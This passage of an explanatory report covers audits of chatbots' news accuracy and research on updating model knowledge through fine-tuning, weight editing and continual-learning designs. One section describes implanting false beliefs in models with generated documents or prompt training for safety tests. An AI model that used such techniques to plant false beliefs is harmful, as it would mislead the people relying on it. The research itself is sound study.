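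The chatbots did worst in Hindi, with 79% accuracy against 89% to 91% in the other languages. They could write fluent Hindi but often relied on English pages that gave different details. For example, BBC Hindi reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but one model answered 10% after finding an English page that put the figure at 10% to 12%. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, notes that all the searches came from servers in the United States, which may have made English results more likely. For the same reason, these systems could have trouble finding a new movement that only local newspapers cover.

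Other audits report much higher error rates. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists found a significant problem in 45% of 2,709 answers and a significant accuracy problem in 20%. Leaving aside poor sourcing, they found significant problems in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, but only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

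Some of the errors in that audit were simply outdated facts. RTHK's *AI not a reliable source of news, study finds* (2025) reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as pope after he had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him. According to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, some answers also named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz took office. These should have been among the easiest errors to prevent with a web search.

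The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that a later audit by the startup Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections. Forum AI used its own AI model to grade the answers, so this figure needs some caution. It may still be consistent with Suzgun and colleagues' results, because a full answer can contain many claims. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, an answer with ten claims has about a 40% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Suzgun and colleagues also found that accuracy was 16 to 17 percentage points lower when they removed the answer options from one day's questions.

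### Accepting news that is false

Chatbots have also treated misinformation and satire as fact. When Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, several models repeated false information, in some cases after Full Fact had written about the claim. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented jokes from a comedy programme as evidence.

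NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports more favourable results. The American broadcaster and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. In one of these stories, Russian-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine for Russia's shelling of a historic Ukrainian monastery. When the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, every chatbot corrected the premise.

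On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. They failed less often than search engines, which NPR counted as failing only if every relevant link on the first page gave false information. The AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than both. Google objected that the questions did not reflect normal use and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links.

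Every question in NPR's test rested on a false story, however, so a chatbot that rejected every surprising claim would have scored perfectly. It would also have denied that the US had captured Maduro. A fair test needs both true and false claims, and Suzgun and colleagues' audit comes closer to this. They changed one detail in some of the American and Canadian questions, such as by crediting a figure to the wrong organisation, and added an option to answer that there was not enough information. They gave four of the models 100 such questions each.

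| Model | Correct on ordinary questions | Noticed the false detail | Correct when the question contained a false detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 36% | 19% |

GPT-5 did little better than the 17% that guessing would give. In its reasoning, Claude often pointed out the false detail but still chose a wrong answer, while Grok often chose the right answer without detecting the false detail. The models probably did better in NPR's test because false stories from governments attract fact-checkers, whose articles then appear in search results, whereas nobody publishes a correction of a small mistake that a user has just made. Such mistakes are also less serious than blaming the wrong country for an attack, so the low scores don't mean that these chatbots would accept a major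 hoax as easily.

### How up to date chatbots were in late 2026

Chatbots still sometimes gave outdated answers in autumn 2026. The Tom's Guide article *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?* asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini five questions about recent events and products. All three correctly named Spain as the winner of the World Cup. Claude described a feature of Apple's newest phone software but named the previous year's iPhones as the latest, even with search turned on. The test used an older Claude model and too few questions to rank the products, but it shows that a chatbot can be current on one fact and outdated on another within the same subject.

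Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a much larger check. From mid-July 2026, Full Fact staff asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* lists the chatbots as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. They answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive political subjects. But on 15 September DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as Britain's prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.

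Full Fact repeated its questions daily, which revealed errors that a single test could have missed. Asked when England had last won a major football trophy, several models answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer was 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. Since these models could get the right answer on some days, a lack of available information doesn't explain their wrong answers on others.

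Some of the outdated figures were more than a year old. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave the weekly payment for asylum seekers as £8.86, which the government had replaced with £9.95 in June 2025. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said the chatbots gave correct and outdated answers in the same confident tone, TRT Haber reports.

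## Writing news into the weights

A chatbot that finds the current prime minister through a search still has the old one in its weights, so it has to search again next time. Fine-tuning could remove that need because it changes the weights. It can easily get a model to repeat a piece of news, but getting the model to use the news is much harder, and later training can undo both.

### Reciting a sentence and using it

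Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on the sentence "The prime minister of Velland is Ines Marr." As in pretraining, a program adjusts the weights to reduce

loss = −log P(next token | preceding text; W)

which is the token's surprisal. After enough repetitions, the model gives "Ines Marr" a probability close to 1 after those words. The loss is then close to zero, and further repetition changes almost nothing. At no point does the program check whether the model knows who will represent Velland at a summit, or which party is now in power. Those answers change only if the adjustments happen to affect the parts of the model that produce them.

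When the news is in the prompt, by contrast, the model can use it while working out an answer. In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) measured how much this matters. They wrote 75 short news items, 15 each on mathematics, coding, discoveries, records and world events, with five multiple-choice questions about the consequences of each. One mathematics item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y)·y, and the model must then find the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. The events include the dissolution of the European Union and a Canadian victory in the 2026 World Cup. The items were supposed to be hypothetical, but in one of them Donald Trump launches a cryptocurrency, which he did in January 2025.

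Park and colleagues tested six Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. Models with at least 3 billion weights did well when the news was in the prompt, while the two smallest often failed even then. Plain fine-tuning on the news gave poor results even at the best point in each training run, which is the point the researchers reported. By the end of training, its accuracy was almost always zero. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so these models had probably stopped answering in a usable form.

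### Having the model write its own study material

The researchers then had each model prepare study material while the news was in its prompt, and trained it on that material without the news. They tried three kinds:

- **Paraphrases.** The model reworded the news again and again.
- **Implications.** The model wrote paragraphs about what followed from the news.
- **Questions and answers.** The model wrote questions about the news in one conversation. In another, it reasoned its way to the answers, with instructions to write as if it had already known the news.

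Each method produced 1,024 training conversations per item. Training on questions and answers worked best, and in the larger models it raised accuracy on mathematics and coding almost to the level achieved with the news in the prompt. One likely reason is that questions and answers train a model to bring up the news when a question depends on it, while paraphrases only train it to state the news when somebody asks about the topic. The result may also be inflated, because with so many practice questions per item, some were probably close to the test questions.

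The gains on events were smaller. Park and colleagues say that, outside mathematics and coding, it remains difficult to train a model to do as well as it does with the news in its prompt. They don't establish why. One possible reason is that every question about addiplication can be answered from its definition, and a model can practise with any pair of numbers, while a sentence about the end of the European Union leaves open what happens to trade, borders or courts. The study material also contains any mistakes the model makes while writing it. In one sample, a model with 1.5 billion weights confused winning the World Cup with hosting it.

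### Two side effects

In the same experiments, the models learned almost nothing from the questions when the news came at the start of each training conversation, before the question and answer. Park and colleagues call this "contextual shadowing".

The loss formula may explain this. Suppose a model gives "Marr" a probability P of 0.01 when asked without any news, and 0.95 when the news appears just above the question. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 4.6 in the first case and 0.05 in the second. Training pushes up the model's output score for "Marr" in proportion to 1 − P, so the push is about twenty times weaker when the news comes first. The model can already copy the answer from its context, so training changes the weights less.

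News reports normally put the main fact in the headline and explain it afterwards, so a developer who trains a model on whole articles may lose much of the benefit of the explanations. Some of the benefit must remain, though, because other researchers have taught models facts by training them on many varied documents.

The second side effect is that training on a piece of news can make a model worse at using the same news in its prompt. As the model with 7 billion weights got better at answering the events items without the news, it got worse at answering them with the news in its prompt. Park and colleagues saw this "curse of overexposure" in most training runs but not all, and longer training often reversed it. They could not identify the cause. A chatbot that relied on both frequent fine-tuning and web search might therefore get worse at using search results about the events it had been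 trained on.

### Twenty facts in a row

News keeps arriving, so a model also has to keep old updates when it receives new ones. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught Qwen3 models twenty invented facts, training each one into the weights before starting the next. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They tested each fact with five types of question.

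| Type | Question about Zorvathine | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | How does it change phase? | It melts below −10 °C |
| Paraphrase | What happens to it below −10 °C? | It melts |
| Application | How would you turn solid Zorvathine into liquid? | Cool it below −10 °C |
| Composition | Would a Zorvathine container stay solid with liquid nitrogen in it? | No, the cold would melt it |
| Counterfactual | How does it react to cooling, unlike an ordinary metal? | It melts |

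Strict grading required the answer to the question, while lenient grading also accepted a reply that only stated the fact. A model that replies to the liquid nitrogen question that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C passes the lenient test but fails the strict one. The difference between the two scores therefore measures how often a model can state a fact but not use it.

One group of models was trained on the same statement, repeated in two fixed formats. Another was trained on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences. After training on a single fact, lenient accuracy exceeded strict accuracy by 26 to 28 percentage points with repeated statements and by 3 to 4 points with varied examples. Repeating the statement eight times as often did not consistently improve the models' use of the fact. But training on 24 different prompts that asked only for the fact or a restatement,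 without covering its consequences, reduced the difference from 27.4 to 5.4 points.

This seems to conflict with Park and colleagues' finding that paraphrases helped little. Their paraphrases may have helped little because they always answered some version of "Tell me more about this topic", so there was little variety in the requests, even though the answers varied.

After training models on all twenty facts, O'Neill and colleagues retested them on the first nineteen. Strict accuracy was 1% for models trained on repeated statements and 46% for those trained on varied examples. On a second set of invented facts, the figures were 3% and 37%.

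They also tried distillation, in which a "student" model learns to match the word probabilities of a "teacher". The teacher was a copy of the same model with the new fact in its prompt, and the student's prompt omitted that fact. When the student trained on text generated by the teacher, its final accuracy on earlier facts was 13%. When it trained on text it had generated itself, with the teacher supplying better probabilities for each word, accuracy was 27% or 31%, depending on how the training weighted the differences between the two models' probabilities. Both approaches did worse than direct training on varied examples, although they used the same prompts.

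### Later training decides what survives

O'Neill and colleagues tested what protects a fact from being forgotten by teaching models one fact and then ten more, varying the teaching method separately for each stage. They repeated this with 24 different first facts. The table shows strict accuracy on the first fact after all eleven had been taught.

| How the model learned the first fact | Ten later facts taught by repetition | Ten later facts taught with varied examples |
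|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Changing the method for the later facts made a difference of about 38 points, but changing it for the first fact had no clear effect. A developer who carefully taught a model about Marr's appointment could therefore lose most of the benefit by updating the model carelessly the next month.

Variety may be only part of the reason. Repeating one sentence for 24 steps moved the weights further than 24 steps of varied examples did, and larger movements generally cause more forgetting. O'Neill and colleagues did not control for the size of the movement, so smaller updates might protect old facts even without more variety.

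A fact that a model can no longer use may still leave a trace. The researchers measured the log-probability of a sentence stating each fact and calculated

trace = (log P at the end − log P before learning) / (log P just after learning − log P before learning)

A trace of 1 means the whole increase remained, and 0 means none did. In 54 cases, a model trained by repetition failed every question about a fact, yet the median trace was 0.69. About 69% of the wrong answers in these cases contained material from a fact taught later. Such a model might answer a question about Zorvathine with something it had learned about an unrelated invention.

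That pattern suggests that later facts interfered with the old ones without erasing them. The evidence is indirect, because a raised probability for one sentence does not mean that anyone could get the model to answer correctly again. After twenty facts taught with varied examples, the model's average accuracy on a small set of mathematics, general knowledge and formatting tasks had also fallen, from 81% to 62%. That is a large loss for twenty facts, though a developer could reduce it by teaching many facts together or mixing in older material.

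### Editing one fact at a time

Since 2022, researchers have also tried to change single facts by altering selected weights directly. Well-known methods include ROME and MEMIT, and a later one is AlphaEdit. They treat part of a model as a lookup table, in which a matrix of weights W turns an internal code k for a subject, such as Velland, into a code v for what the model has stored about it. The editor looks for a small change Δ such that

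(W + Δ)k = v*

where v* is a code that leads to the new answer.

A change of prime minister should also alter some related facts, such as the country's representative at summits, and leave others alone, such as its capital. Researchers call these consequences ripple effects. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured them for five editing methods on GPT-J, an old model with 6 billion weights. On average, the edits updated 63% of the related facts that should have changed and disturbed 65% of those that should have stayed the same. The paper's own method, which coordinates the related changes and blocks edits that look risky, improved both measures by at least 7%, but many errors remain.

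Tests on a newer model show that a successful edit may achieve little. Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, taught Qwen3-32B about realistic changes of government officials, company heads and headquarters, with invented people as the new office-holders. After editing with ROME, the model gave the new fact 90% of the time when the question had its original wording. The table gives results for harder questions, which the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

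| Method | New fact, reworded question | Question that also needs older knowledge | Question that needs two or three new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.7% | 3.0% | 13.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 4.3% | 15.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers | 100% | 86.5% | 36.5% |
| Gao and colleagues' method | 99.4% | 93.8% | 71.9% |

Their method presents each change in a background story, has the model write questions that depend on the change, and distils the answers into a student model that usually isn't given the story. This resembles the question-and-answer method in *New News*, except that the new fact is always an intermediate step towards some other answer.

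### Why a stored fact goes unused

The 86.5% for ordinary fine-tuning looks suspiciously high compared with other results. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, fine-tuned six models on biomedical and academic facts. The models recalled at least 97% of the facts but correctly answered only 5% to 18% of questions that chained two of them.

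*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) distinguishes questions answered by the new fact from questions that use it to reach another answer, which probably explains much of the difference. "Who leads the country where the Quorates began?" is the first kind, because the answer is "Marr", the word that training made more likely. "Which university did Velland's prime minister attend?" is the second kind, because the model has to identify Marr and then recall Marr's university. Ordinary fine-tuning was right 81% to 89% of the time on the first kind and about 30% of the time on the second. Gao and colleagues' test appears to contain many questions of the first kind. AlphaEdit's low score is also consistent with Shi's results, since its edits rarely worked when a question described the subject without naming it.

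Dai and colleagues looked for the missing information inside their models. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and they copied its internal state for the subject of a question from one layer to another. This added no new information, but it multiplied accuracy on chained questions by between 2.2 and 6.2. That is an upper limit, because they chose the most effective layers in hindsight. Still, it suggests that the models had stored the facts where later steps of the calculation could not use them. Further training may never correct this, because the training loss is already very small once a model can recite a fact.

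Shi gives a more specific account. To answer the university question, a model's middle layers have to represent "Velland's prime minister" as a particular person. Fine-tuning mainly changes the later layers, which choose the words, so the middle layers may still represent Orr. Shi therefore added a penalty during training:

penalty = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h is the model's internal state after a phrase such as "the prime minister of Velland", and e is the original model's state after reading Marr's name in a neutral sentence. A second penalty discourages changes to the model's knowledge of other countries' prime ministers. The trained models answered 62% to 71% of the questions that depended on a new fact, compared with 51% to 54% for the original models on the same questions with the old facts.

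This is a large improvement, but the models still forgot 34% to 54% of the facts of the same kind that they had known about other subjects. Ordinary fine-tuning made them forget even more. The method also needs a useful state, e, to copy, so it suits a politician the model already knows. A model that has never encountered the Quorates has no such state.

Gao and colleagues argue that updating knowledge is a reasoning problem, whereas Shi concludes that the reasoning is intact but the fact is stored in the wrong form. When Shi trained models in a similar way to Gao and colleagues, accuracy reached only 34% to 38% on questions that used a new fact as an intermediate step. That favours Shi's explanation, but Shi used much smaller models than Gao and colleagues did, and only about five practice questions per fact.

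Most of these tests also required an immediate answer. A model that first writes "Velland's prime minister is Ines Marr" has the fact in its context and can use it in the rest of its answer. However, Gao and colleagues found that models edited with ROME and similar methods still struggled when they reasoned step by step.

### How firmly models hold implanted beliefs

A model might use a new fact in a test but drop it as soon as somebody objects. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this by implanting false facts in Llama 3.3 70B in three ways. They wrote persuasive prompts, edited the weights with AlphaEdit, or fine-tuned the model on 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true. They mixed these documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages to stop the model from bringing up the fact in unrelated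 conversations.

Editing did poorly throughout. Prompting worked well on related tasks, but prompted models often abandoned the claim when challenged. Models trained on documents usually kept to it, even when told they had just been trained on something false or after four rounds of argument with another model. These models more often abandoned claims that contradicted basic science.

Some of the false facts were about political events after the model's cutoff. One was that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025, when it actually joined. These facts were among the easiest to implant. In a smaller model, a statistical test of internal activity could not distinguish them from true statements.

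This result is less encouraging for real news than it looks. The researchers picked surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and often implanted the claim that they had not happened. The model already leaned towards that version before the training, whereas training on news of a real upheaval has to overturn what the model would have guessed. The trained model also declined to answer 20% of open questions about them because the events came after its cutoff, and the scores leave out those refusals.

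Firmness can also be a disadvantage. A model that defends Marr's appointment against every objection might reject a true report of her successor. It would also defend a hoax that had got into its training documents.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to get similar results without retraining for every fact. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, putting each document's fact in a marked part of the prompt, so that the model would treat any statement there as its own knowledge. With 10,000 training facts, the share of answers that treated the statement this way rose from 9% to 86% on simple questions about facts the model had never trained on. When challenged, the model still held these beliefs less firmly than when it was trained separately on each fact.

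For events after its cutoff, the model tended to say that its information came from the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger count this as a failure because they want a model that sincerely acts on false beliefs in safety tests, but naming the source would be good behaviour for a chatbot reporting recent news. They also found that separate training on a single false fact made a model worse at telling real people and places from fictional ones. If training on true news has the same effect, it could make a model worse at spotting hoaxes.

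### From invented facts to real politics

When facts are invented, researchers can be confident that a model learned them during the experiment. O'Neill and colleagues' model answered only 4% of their questions correctly before the new training, so almost all of its later correct answers came from that training. Their findings about repetition and forgetting probably also apply to news of a new prime minister, because "Ines Marr governs Velland" has much the same form as a statement about Zorvathine.

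The content is less similar, because Zorvathine contradicts what a model has learned about every other metal, whereas a new prime minister only replaces one name in a pattern the model already has. O'Neill and colleagues warn that fine-tuning works differently on facts that conflict with existing knowledge. Their results may therefore understate how well fine-tuning works for routine political changes, and be a better guide to shocks such as the end of Velland's monarchy.

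Invented facts also seldom have a history. Tests of fact editing normally count the old answer as wrong, even when the question is about the past, and Orr was prime minister in 2024. A model could pass every test described here and still claim that Marr governed Velland in 2020. Real changes recorded in Wikipedia, with dates for both the old and new facts, are better for checking whether a model knows when each fact was true.

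Test questions need definite answers, which further limits what they cover. Park and colleagues tried having OpenAI's models write news items, but many were too vague to support good questions, so they wrote almost all of the items by hand. Early reports about the Quorates would be vague in the same way. One newspaper might call them a party and another a fraud, and nobody could yet say what they meant for the next election. These experiments don't show what a model would learn from such vague and conflicting reports.

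The end of a regularity is even harder to train into a model. Until somebody writes that Velland's mining towns no longer pick the winner, there is no statement of the change to train on, and two or three reports of recent results would probably do little to change the weights.

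## Designs for learning after release

A system that learns after release has to update knowledge that is out of date, keep the rest intact, and do both while the new information is still current. Fine-tuning can teach a model about recent events but often damages what it already knew. A test has to measure both learning and retention, because a system that learned nothing would score perfectly on retention.

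Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, use two scores:

consolidation rate = (A_after − A_before) / (A_context − A_before)

retention rate = B_after / B_before

A is the score on questions that the new information should affect, and B is the score on questions it should not. A_context is the score with the information in the prompt. Suppose a model correctly answers 10% of questions about Marr's government before an update, 90% with the news in its prompt, and 70% after the update without the news in its prompt. The update raised its score by 60 points and the prompt raised it by 80, so its consolidation rate is 60/80, or 75%. Neither score depends on how long the update took, so a design that takes a year to update can score as well as one that takes a minute.

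### A fast store and a slow store

Many designs borrow from complementary learning systems, a theory of memory that James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly published in 1995. *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* (Suri and Manocha, 2026) summarises the theory. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, records single episodes quickly and exactly but does not connect them. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, slowly combines many episodes into general knowledge, losing details in the process. The brain moves material from the hippocampus to the neocortex by replaying recent episodes among older ones, which limits how much existing knowledge the new material overwrites.

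*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares current language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep old memories but cannot form new long-term ones. The comparison helps describe the problem, but resembling a brain does not make a design work better.

### Retraining and external memory

The oldest solution is to train a new model on old and new text together. This prevents most forgetting, but *Language Models Need Sleep* calls it too expensive for frequent updates. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of the advantage of training on everything together. A model that trained on 3,000 facts at once recalled 61.2% of them. When a model learned the same facts in successive batches, it recalled 31.0% if it also rehearsed earlier material and roughly 12% if it did not.

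External memory adds information without overwriting anything in the model's weights. A program, often another language model, picks out facts from a conversation or article, stores them as text and retrieves the relevant ones later. Anyone with access can correct or delete an item. But Suri and Manocha point out that errors build up, because the program may miss an implicit fact or later retrieve the wrong one. The program also cannot store a pattern that no single passage states. In Suri and Manocha's tests, storing one long conversation with Mem0, one such program, took an average of 49 calls to a language model and about 490,000 tokens.

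### Small additions to the weights: Cortex

Between these two lies a family of methods that change or add only a few weights. The best known, low-rank adaptation, freezes a matrix of weights W and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers. If B is 4,000 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,000, training changes only the 64,000 numbers in B and A. Other methods, called "sparse", train only a small share of the existing weights.

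Cortex, from ByteDance and two Chinese universities, comes in a low-rank version and a "structural" version that adds new units to the network. Both work as follows:

1. The model receives the new information in its prompt and writes questions that the information might help to answer.
2. It answers them with the information still in the prompt.
3. A copy trains to give the same word probabilities, and to have similar internal states, without the information. Only the newly added weights change.
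4. The copy also practises questions from earlier updates, with answers from the model as it was just before the current one.

The first three steps resemble the self-written study material in *New News*. Zhang and colleagues tested the whole procedure on a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion weights, which learned 50 facts one after another. The structural version ended with a consolidation rate of 88.9% and a retention rate of 99.8%. The low-rank version reached 80.6% and 97.2%. The best of the older methods, ROME, had a consolidation rate of 28.5%.

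These results are much better than those of the twenty-fact study, though the two studies used different models and questions. A familiar weakness remains in drawing inferences from new facts. The structural version gave the new fact 95.3% of the time when asked for it, but correctly answered only 49.4% of the questions that required a further inference. The low-rank version correctly answered 30.7% of those questions.

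With step 4, accuracy on earlier facts stayed above 96% after 25 further updates, but without it accuracy fell to 40.5% for the structural version and 8.0% for the low-rank one. The weights that held those facts were frozen, but later additions had changed their inputs and how the rest of the network used their outputs.

This causes a problem when news contradicts what the model learned earlier. The experiment did not test this case, because its 50 facts were all compatible. Suppose Marr leaves office too. The practice questions would include "Who governs Velland?" with the previous version's answer, "Marr". Unless something removed that question, the procedure would train the model to keep the outdated answer while it was learning the new one.

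Another test is closer to the case of a new movement with a new name. The models were given short documentation for 15 Python packages released between November 2025 and February 2026. When the models learned all 15 together, Cortex recovered 45% to 80% of the benefit of having the documentation in the prompt, depending on the model and version. So a model can learn to use something it has never encountered. But the packages had accurate manuals, which a young movement like the Quorates would lack.

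### Weights that change during reading

In test-time training, a model updates some of its weights while it processes a text. *Titans* (2025), a Google design, adds a memory module that stores surprising events more strongly. In simplified form, the module M learns to turn a code k into a code v by reducing the error

L = ‖Mk − v‖²

M_new = αM_old − η × 2(Mk − v)kᵀ

Here α controls how much old memory survives and η controls how strongly the module learns. If M already maps "prime minister of Velland" to "Orr", another mention of Orr gives an error near zero and adds almost nothing. The first mention of Marr gives a large error and so a large change. In this design, unlike in an ordinary model, surprise directly affects what the system stores. But a hoax or a misprint would also produce a large error, and the formula has no term for whether a report is true.

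*Nested Learning* extends this to a chain of memory blocks that update at different speeds. One block might change every few hundred tokens and another only after many thousands. Behrouz and colleagues describe an ordinary transformer as the extreme case, with a context that changes at every token and weights that never change. They converted two Llama 3 models to this arrangement, called Hope, and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. When new categories kept arriving, the converted models classified texts better than the same models with ordinary in-context learning. In separate tests on long documents, performance fell when the slowest block updated more often, which suggests that a model needs some memory that changes rarely.

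Google's *Language Models Need Sleep* (June 2026) adds periods in which the model takes in little or nothing new. In the first phase, it unlocks new weights and transfers recent memories into them. In the second, "dreaming", it writes its own practice material and trains on the most useful examples. The researchers tested this by having the model answer questions about Wikipedia passages without the passages in front of it.

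| Method | Accuracy after one passage | Accuracy after 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the passages | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Fine-tuning without dreaming | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL, an earlier method that also writes its own practice material | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep with four levels of memory | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |

Most of the gain came from the self-written practice material, and the advantage over SEAL was only two or three percentage points. The results for Manchu and Kalamang, two languages the models had not seen in training, were more distinctive. With ordinary in-context learning, models translated much worse when they learned one language after the other. The version of Hope with three consolidation stages also learned them in sequence, but it translated both almost as well as when it learned each separately.

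Independent results are less favourable to this family. *Titans Revisited* (2025) reports that a reimplemented memory module reduced the information lost when a long text was split into chunks, but that updating the module produced no meaningful learning if the rest of the model was frozen. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with the Python packages, two other methods of this kind kept 98% to 101% of the models' old performance, but mostly because they learned very little, with consolidation rates between −9% and 11%.

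### From a conversation to a weight change in one pass: CLAM

Cortex has to train again for every update. Suri and Manocha's system, CLAM, instead uses a second network that has learned in advance how to turn text into a weight change. This network reads the internal activity that each conversation produces in the main model and merges it into a state Q of fixed size:

Q_new = (1 − g) × Q_old + g × x

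Here x is what the network extracted from the latest conversation, and the gate g, between 0 and 1, determines how much of x replaces the old state. A final rescaling keeps the numbers in range. After the last conversation, the network converts Q into a low-rank addition to the main model's weights. A separate store keeps the original text and supplies relevant excerpts when someone asks a question, so the design has both a slow and a fast store.

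The first three rows below give accuracy on LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations. The last two cover only the questions about changed facts in another test, LongMemEval-S.

| Questions | What the model could use | Gemma 2 (2B) | Qwen3 (4B) | Mistral (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | Weight change alone | 21.9% | 22.0% | 23.8% |
| LoCoMo | Excerpts alone | 40.6% | 40.6% | 47.7% |
| LoCoMo | Both | 47.7% | 51.6% | 55.3% |
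| Changed facts | Excerpts alone | 62.1% | 62.1% | 62.1% |
| Changed facts | Both | 51.7% | 55.2% | 69.0% |

On LoCoMo, the weight change added 12 to 15 percentage points on the 36% of questions where the excerpts missed the necessary evidence. When the researchers supplied exactly the right passages, it still added about 5 points for the two smaller models but nothing for Mistral. The weight change therefore seems to contain something that the excerpts do not. Building the memory with Qwen3 took about 10 seconds per conversation, compared with about 200 for Mem0.

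On questions about changed facts, the full system answered 51 of 87 correctly across the three models, against 54 with excerpts alone (the percentages correspond to 29 questions per model). The difference is too small to show that the weight change did harm, but there is no sign that it helped with these questions, which matter most here. CLAM also learned from invented conversations with individual users, and nobody has shown that the same network would work on a stream of news.

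### Eight methods on one model

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) compares eight existing methods on the same model, Qwen3-8B, whereas most studies test a new design on tasks that suit it. Two of the eight methods do not change the model's weights. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the instructions in the prompt and keeps the versions that score best, while ACE maintains a "playbook" of advice.

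Four methods train all the weights. SFT is ordinary fine-tuning. SDFT also trains the model to keep its outputs close to those of its previous version. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, has the model try several answers and reinforces those that score above the group's average. SDPO trains on pairs of the model's better and worse answers. The last two methods compress text. Cartridges turns documents into a small block that the model loads like a saved context, and In-place TTT changes some weights for each input and then resets them.

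To study abrupt change, the researchers compared copies of Wikipedia from 20 November 2025, 1 December 2025, 1 January 2026 and 1 February 2026. For each of the three intervals, they collected 500 changed facts for training and 50 for testing, along with 50 facts that stayed the same throughout. An answer counted as right if it shared enough words with the correct one.

For gradual change, the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether each company's share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. Each report is only weak evidence of how the price will move, so a model can improve only by combining evidence from many reports. The last column covers years that the model had not yet trained on.

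| Method | Changed facts | Unchanged facts | Share prices in later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Highest scores, 18% in the first interval and 24% in the last | Fell from 32% to 26% | Got worse |
| ACE | Smaller gain | Smaller loss | Got worse |
| SFT | No gain in a filtered version of the test | No loss in the filtered version | Near chance |
| SDFT | Little learning | Fell from about 30% to 15% | Rose to about 62% |
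| SDPO | Little learning | Smaller loss | Held up |
| GRPO | 1.6 points above the untrained model on average | Roughly steady | Fell clearly |
| Cartridges | 0.8 points below the untrained model on average | Best preserved, with In-place TTT | About 55% to 58% |
| In-place TTT | Little change | Best preserved, with Cartridges | No better than the untrained model |

The ranking nearly reverses between the two tests. GEPA and GRPO did best on changed facts and badly on share prices, while SDFT did the opposite. SDFT pulls the model towards its previous version, which helped average out noise but also held the model to old answers. GRPO depends on a reliable signal of which answers to reinforce, and share prices often move for reasons unrelated to the report.

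Two further tests are consistent with these findings. When the model learned tool use, finance and biology in turn, GEPA improved greatly on finance but lost almost all of that gain during the biology stage. Only SDFT finished at or above its starting point in all three. In a test of linked tasks in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and then using it, ACE raised a larger model's success on three-step tasks from 32.4% to 46.5%.

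The overall pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers. Each of the 50 test questions is worth two percentage points, so GRPO's average gain is less than one question. GEPA's procedure rewarded it for changed facts and never tested it on unchanged ones, which favoured the pattern it showed. The methods that trained all the weights made only one pass over the 500 facts, while in *New News*, models needed far more practice. If the 50 test facts were not among the 500, as the separate counts suggest, low scores on them are to be expected.

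Many of the "changed facts" were not real changes. One test item gives Buenos Aires as the new twin city of São Paulo, but a city can have several twins, and an editor may only have reordered the list. The researchers therefore built a filtered version that kept only meaningful updates and gave credit for partly correct answers. The damage to unchanged facts almost disappeared, so the first test had overstated it. Most of the learning disappeared too. Only SDPO and GRPO improved, and they reached only about 0.22 in the last interval, where the untrained model scored 0.17.

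### Fast rules and slow rules

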